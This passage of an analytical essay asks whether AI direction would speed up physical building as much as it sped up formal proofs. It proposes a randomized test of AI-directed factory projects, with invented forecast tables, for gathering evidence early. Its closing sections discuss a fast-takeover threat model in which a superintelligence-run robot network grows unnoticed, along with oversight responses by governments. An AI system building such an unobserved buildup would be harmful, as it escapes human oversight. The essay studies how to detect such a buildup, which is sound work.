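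If the slower runs used the same instruments and methods, at least 69% of their time was avoidable (1 − 1/3.2). The 3.2-fold speedup is for protocols that run at the same time, so much of it probably comes from keeping the instruments busy. That would also help in a factory, where idle machines waste capital, but it would help less when each experiment depends on the previous result.

Researchers at North Carolina State University and Brown University use a laboratory called PoLARIS to make brighter light-emitting crystals. They chose the ingredients and the goal. The system then mixed a recipe, measured the result and used the result to choose the next one. Asharq Al-Awsat's *حين يختار المختبر تجربته التالية… الذكاء الاصطناعي يدخل صميم الاكتشاف* reports that the system completed 120 experiments in 12 hours, or one every six minutes.

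Part of that speed comes from running the reactions in tiny flowing droplets, where they finish quickly whoever chooses the recipe. But if a person had needed half an hour to study each result, the same 120 experiments would have taken 72 hours, six times as long. AI direction saves the largest share of the time where the physical step is short. In a foundry where each trial takes four weeks, saving half an hour per trial would make almost no difference.

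When testing is slow, faster thinking can only lengthen the list of things to test. At Chalmers University of Technology in Sweden, an AI system generated 1,933 hypotheses about yeast, involving 16 amino acids. The researchers picked hypotheses about five of the amino acids for the robots to test, according to The Brighter Side of News' *Scientists build an AI that can propose experiments, run them and learn*. People still did some of the physical work and set the boundaries of the research. Asharq Al-Awsat describes a similar gap that is growing in materials research, where algorithms propose new materials faster than laboratories can make and measure them. Automated laboratories also break down, and graduate students repair them, judging by the title of Sisson (2026), *Robots run the experiments. Grad students fix them from bed*.

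### Robots that pick parts and stand up bottles

In factories, AI has so far mostly controlled robots' movements, while people have decided what to build and when. In a pilot that Google DeepMind announced in November 2026, a humanoid robot running the company's Gemini Robotics 2.5 model worked on live Mercedes-Benz production lines in Hungary and Germany. It took metal brackets from bins of loose parts and placed them in trays in the order each car needed, succeeding 96% of the time, according to Infobae's *Google prueba robot humanoide en fábricas de Mercedes-Benz y publica una prueba* (2026).

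A success rate doesn't measure how fast a robot builds. A robot could place 96% of the brackets correctly and still take five times as long as a person to place each one. Even a very fast robot wouldn't help a new car plant open sooner if the plant was waiting for a transformer. DeepMind did report that the new model completed laboratory tasks 20 to 30% faster than its earlier models, but that figure doesn't compare the model with human workers.

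The success rate does affect how many people a production line still needs. Suppose a worker takes 10 seconds to place a bracket and 60 seconds to correct a robot's mistake. Placing a hundred brackets by hand would take 1,000 seconds. With a robot that has a 96% success rate, the worker would spend 240 seconds on corrections, about a quarter of the original labour. At 99.5%, corrections would take an average of 30 seconds, or 3%. UA.News' *Google DeepMind unveils Gemini Robotics 2.5 for robots* reports that Kanishka Rao, a director at DeepMind, expects the last few per cent to be difficult.

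General-purpose language models can also control robots. The benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis tested nine of them on ten household and industrial tasks using a simulated humanoid. Each model wrote code to move the robot, and a separate controller kept it balanced. The best model, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, succeeded in 61 of 100 attempts, as Laurente-Ticong reports in *OpenAI Leads a Humanoid Robot Benchmark*. All nine could steer around packages in a warehouse, but none got any laundry into the washing machine.

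In a smaller experiment by a group called Robocurve, Astra directed real robotic arms to stand three bottles upright. It succeeded in five of ten attempts and took a median of 16.6 minutes. Robocurve then added tools that let Astra adjust the arms' speed and send several commands without waiting for a new AI response before each one. With those tools, it succeeded in all ten attempts and took a median of 4 minutes.

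So about three-quarters of the original time came from the way people had connected the model to the arms, not from process time or a fixed property of the model. Even 4 minutes is very slow for a job that a person could do in seconds, so the AI also added delay, which the earlier equation for an AI's project time allows for. Understanding Robots' *OpenAI’s Astra model is shockingly good at robotics* likewise found that Astra had to pause for seconds at a time to think about its next movement. Anthropic found that models mostly fail when they have to control a robot's joints directly, but can complete real tasks when they supervise a controller that engineers have already trained.

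Running a business tests management more directly than picking up brackets does, and the early results are unimpressive. Binder, who expects AI to transform industry, says watching Anthropic's Claude run a small store is a bit like watching a child run a lemonade stand.

### Proofs that took days instead of years

The gains are far larger in work that is entirely thinking, such as formal verification, which means proving mathematically that a program behaves as it should. Experts spent about 20 person-years verifying seL4, the core of a small operating system. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes a project with a partner company, Theorem, in which Claude proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries. Smith (2026) reports in *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* that the proofs ran to 180 million lines.

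If each of the 123 libraries had needed 20 person-years, as seL4 did, the total would have been about 2,500 person-years. This comparison exaggerates the gain, because the seL4 proof covers what the whole program is supposed to do, while the library proofs cover narrower properties, such as the absence of certain memory errors. But even if each library needed only a hundredth as much work as seL4, the total would be about 25 person-years.

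People kept a larger role when Google DeepMind verified the encryption code of the messaging app Signal. They defined the scope of the work and wrote instructions for the AI agents. The agents produced millions of lines of proof and flagged 1% of the code for people to review, according to *Google DeepMind AI engineers conjure mathematical proof of Signal's encryption protocol* in Tom's Hardware.

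Work on Fermat's Last Theorem allows a closer comparison, because people were already doing the same job. In 2024 Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London started a multi-year effort to turn the theorem's proof into a form that computers can check. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026) reports that Claude finished such a proof in 11 days, working largely on its own. If people would have needed five years, Claude was about 166 times as fast.

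That ratio somewhat overstates Claude's speed. Mathematicians had spent years developing methods for the job, and the 11 days exclude several earlier attempts, although TechRadar's *A famous 129-page proof became 13 million lines of code* reports that those contributed only about 7% of the substantial lines. Still, extrapolating from the human pace would not have given an estimate anywhere near 11 days. Nor would it have predicted how quickly OpenAI's system solved the Navier–Stokes problem about the equations of fluid flow. Mathematicians had failed to solve it for decades, and the system took less than a week, according to Metz in *Cyber Defence*.

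### What forecasters expected

Todd (2026), in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with 18 months of AI progress and found that most had been too low. In December 2024, more than 1,000 surveyed AI researchers gave a median estimate of about 2054 for when AI would solve an open mathematical problem on the level of the Millennium Prize problems, such as Navier–Stokes. AI did so in less than two years. Todd, who was more optimistic than most, had expected AI to score 32% on the FrontierMath test by the end of 2026, but it had reached 94% by September.

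However, Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* found that median forecasts for 2025 were mostly good. On FrontierMath, for example, forecasters expected 40% and the best result was 40.7%. The large misses on mathematics came later. Todd also says that he and most other forecasters were right to expect no large effect on GDP or employment yet.

Forecasters therefore underestimated how quickly AI would improve, but not how quickly it would change the economy. Anyone who expected a slow buildout because they thought AI would stay mediocre now has reason to expect a faster one. Those who expect physical equipment, such as furnaces and electrical transformers, to limit the pace have less reason to revise their view. The lack of large economic change so far is only weak evidence for that view, since AI has only recently become capable of long projects and few firms have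 let it run one.

### Why fast proofs don't imply fast factories

These results refute the general rule that the human pace of work predicts the AI pace. But the argument from slowness depends only on a narrower rule about building, which theorem proving doesn't test because it involves no smelting, curing or shipping. Almost all the time mathematicians spend on a proof is human-made delay, so a faster thinker would have to wait only for computation.

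In the hypothetical 36-month factory project, making the builder's own organisation ten times as fast cut the total to 27 months. Making it 166 times as fast, as in the Fermat example, would cut the total only to 26.1 months, because physical processes and waiting for outsiders take up the other 26.

Proofs can also be checked unusually quickly. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge of Anthropic announced that he had proved the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem about prime numbers, with Claude's help. His proof was about 17 million lines of code. The organisation that develops the checking language declared full confidence in the proof the next day, according to Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results*. An AI can use such a checker to correct thousands of mistakes entirely on a computer. Physical trials seldom give answers that quickly. Even software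 is harder to check than mathematics, as Metz points out, because somebody has to write down how an application should behave before an AI can prove that it does.

People who expect a superintelligence to build quickly can plausibly reply that it would find quicker production methods, which would shorten process time as well. Experts who were wrong about mathematics by decades could be just as wrong about engineering. But the proofs don't show how many physical trials a new method would need.

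### A fair test

A better test would put people and AI in charge of similar building projects. The organisers could find companies that already plan to build small factories or production lines, then pair projects with similar designs, budgets and local rules. A coin toss would decide which project in each pair gets more AI direction. The AI's share could rise in steps:

1. People direct the project with ordinary software.
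2. AI prepares the designs, schedules and permit applications, and people make the decisions.
3. AI makes every decision that the law doesn't reserve for people.
4. AI makes those decisions, and robots do part of the physical work.

Human crews should do the building in the first three steps. Otherwise nobody could tell whether a project finished early because of better direction or more labour.

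Each site would keep a daily log of whether the project was waiting for its own managers, outsiders or a physical process. Each project should be timed until the factory reaches full production, since an AI could open a building early and leave faults to be fixed later. An AI also shouldn't count as faster if it merely pays to get a transformer ahead of other buyers.

The number of projects depends on how large a difference the organisers want to detect. If building times vary by luck as much as in the earlier example (σ = 0.5), the average difference between two groups of n projects, measured in logarithms, has a standard error of

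0.5 × √(2/n).

With ten projects in each group, the standard error is 0.22. Doubling the speed would be a difference of ln 2 = 0.69, about three standard errors, so it would be easy to detect. Detecting a 25% gain in speed as clearly would take about 90 projects in each group. Good matching within pairs would reduce the number of projects needed in both cases.

The organisers should also record what kind of AI they are testing. Epoch AI suggests comparing AIs that work at human speed with AIs that work a hundred times faster, which would show how much thinking speed contributes. The organisers should choose the projects before seeing any results, because the selection can skew them. Understanding Robots' *Why testing robot models is even harder than testing LLMs* describes how Astra briefly topped a robot benchmark of 42 tasks. It did very well on tasks that needed general knowledge and badly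 on precise movements, and might not have come first if the benchmark had included a couple more precision tasks. Similarly, testing AI only on projects with heavy paperwork would make it look more capable than it is.

### Results that would count against each side

Both sides should write down their forecasts for each stage before the first project starts. Here are invented forecasts for the 36-month factory if AI makes nearly all the decisions and human crews build it.

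| Stage | Human-directed time | Fast side's forecast | Slow side's forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decisions by the builder's own organisation | 10 months | 1 month | 3 months |
| Waiting for permits, investors and suppliers | 14 months | 4 months | 12 months |
| Physical processes | 12 months | 8 months | 12 months |
| Total | 36 months | 13 months | 27 months |

Both sides expect the builder's own decisions to speed up, so a gain there would hardly affect the dispute. Results from the other two stages would matter much more. The fast side's case would be weaker if physical processes still took 12 months however much the AI redesigned the work, and the slow side's would be weaker if suppliers and officials responded to better applications and orders in a third of the usual time.

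The total should move people's estimates too. Suppose they expect the following results on each view.

| Average time with AI in charge | Chance on the fast view | Chance on the slow view | A 50% belief in the fast view becomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 16 months | 50% | 5% | 91% |
| 16 to 24 months | 35% | 30% | 54% |
| Over 24 months | 15% | 65% | 19% |

These percentages are guesses, and people on each side might want to change them before the test. Under them, an average below 16 months would be ten times as likely if the fast view is right than if the slow view is, and an average above 24 months would be a little over four times as likely if the slow view is right. A fast result is stronger evidence because a superintelligence could presumably manage at least as well as today's AI, while a slow result might only mean that today's AI manages poorly.

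### Testing systems that are not superintelligent

Running more projects with the same model can't remove that ambiguity. An AI that runs a shop badly may also run a building site badly, and results from more sites would mostly confirm that it is a bad manager.

Repeating the test with better models would help more. Suppose three successive generations of AI finish the same kind of factory in 30, 27 and 25.5 months. Each gain is half the one before, and if that continued, the time would never fall below 24 months. That floor would be a rough estimate of the delay that better direction can't remove with the methods those models use. Times of 30, 22 and 16 months would show no floor yet. Neither pattern would be conclusive, because a much more capable AI might find a very different way to build. But if several large improvements in AI barely shortened building time, people who expect a superintelligence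 to build fast would need to explain why the next improvement should shorten it much more.

### Evidence that arrives too late

A project directed by a superintelligence would be the most informative, but by the time the first factory was finished, people might have little time left, or no power, to act on what they had learned.

An AI-run buildup would probably show up even later in national and world statistics. Suppose an AI-run network starts with 50,000 robots, 1% of the world's present stock, and doubles every year, while the rest of the stock keeps growing at about 9%. In its first three years, the network would add roughly one, two and three percentage points to the growth rate of the world's robot stock, which an ordinary investment boom could also do. By then the network would have 400,000 robots, and most of the fast-takeover window would have passed.

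The proposed test would also be slow if it relied on building whole factories. A human-directed project that takes three years would finish long after newer models had replaced the AI it was meant to be compared with. The organisers could get useful answers sooner from shorter jobs, such as refitting an existing production line, which Denain and Rivière think takes 6 to 10 months in an American car plant. Smaller tasks, such as a permit application or a supplier's quotation, take weeks. Publishing the log for each stage as it ends would let both sides update their views before the project finishes.

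Early results are useful only if someone is ready to act on them. Governments could decide in advance how they would respond if AI direction halved building times. For example, they could require companies to report large AI-run sites, or inspect those sites more often. If they waited for the result before discussing this, the discussion could take up much of the time gained by the early warning.
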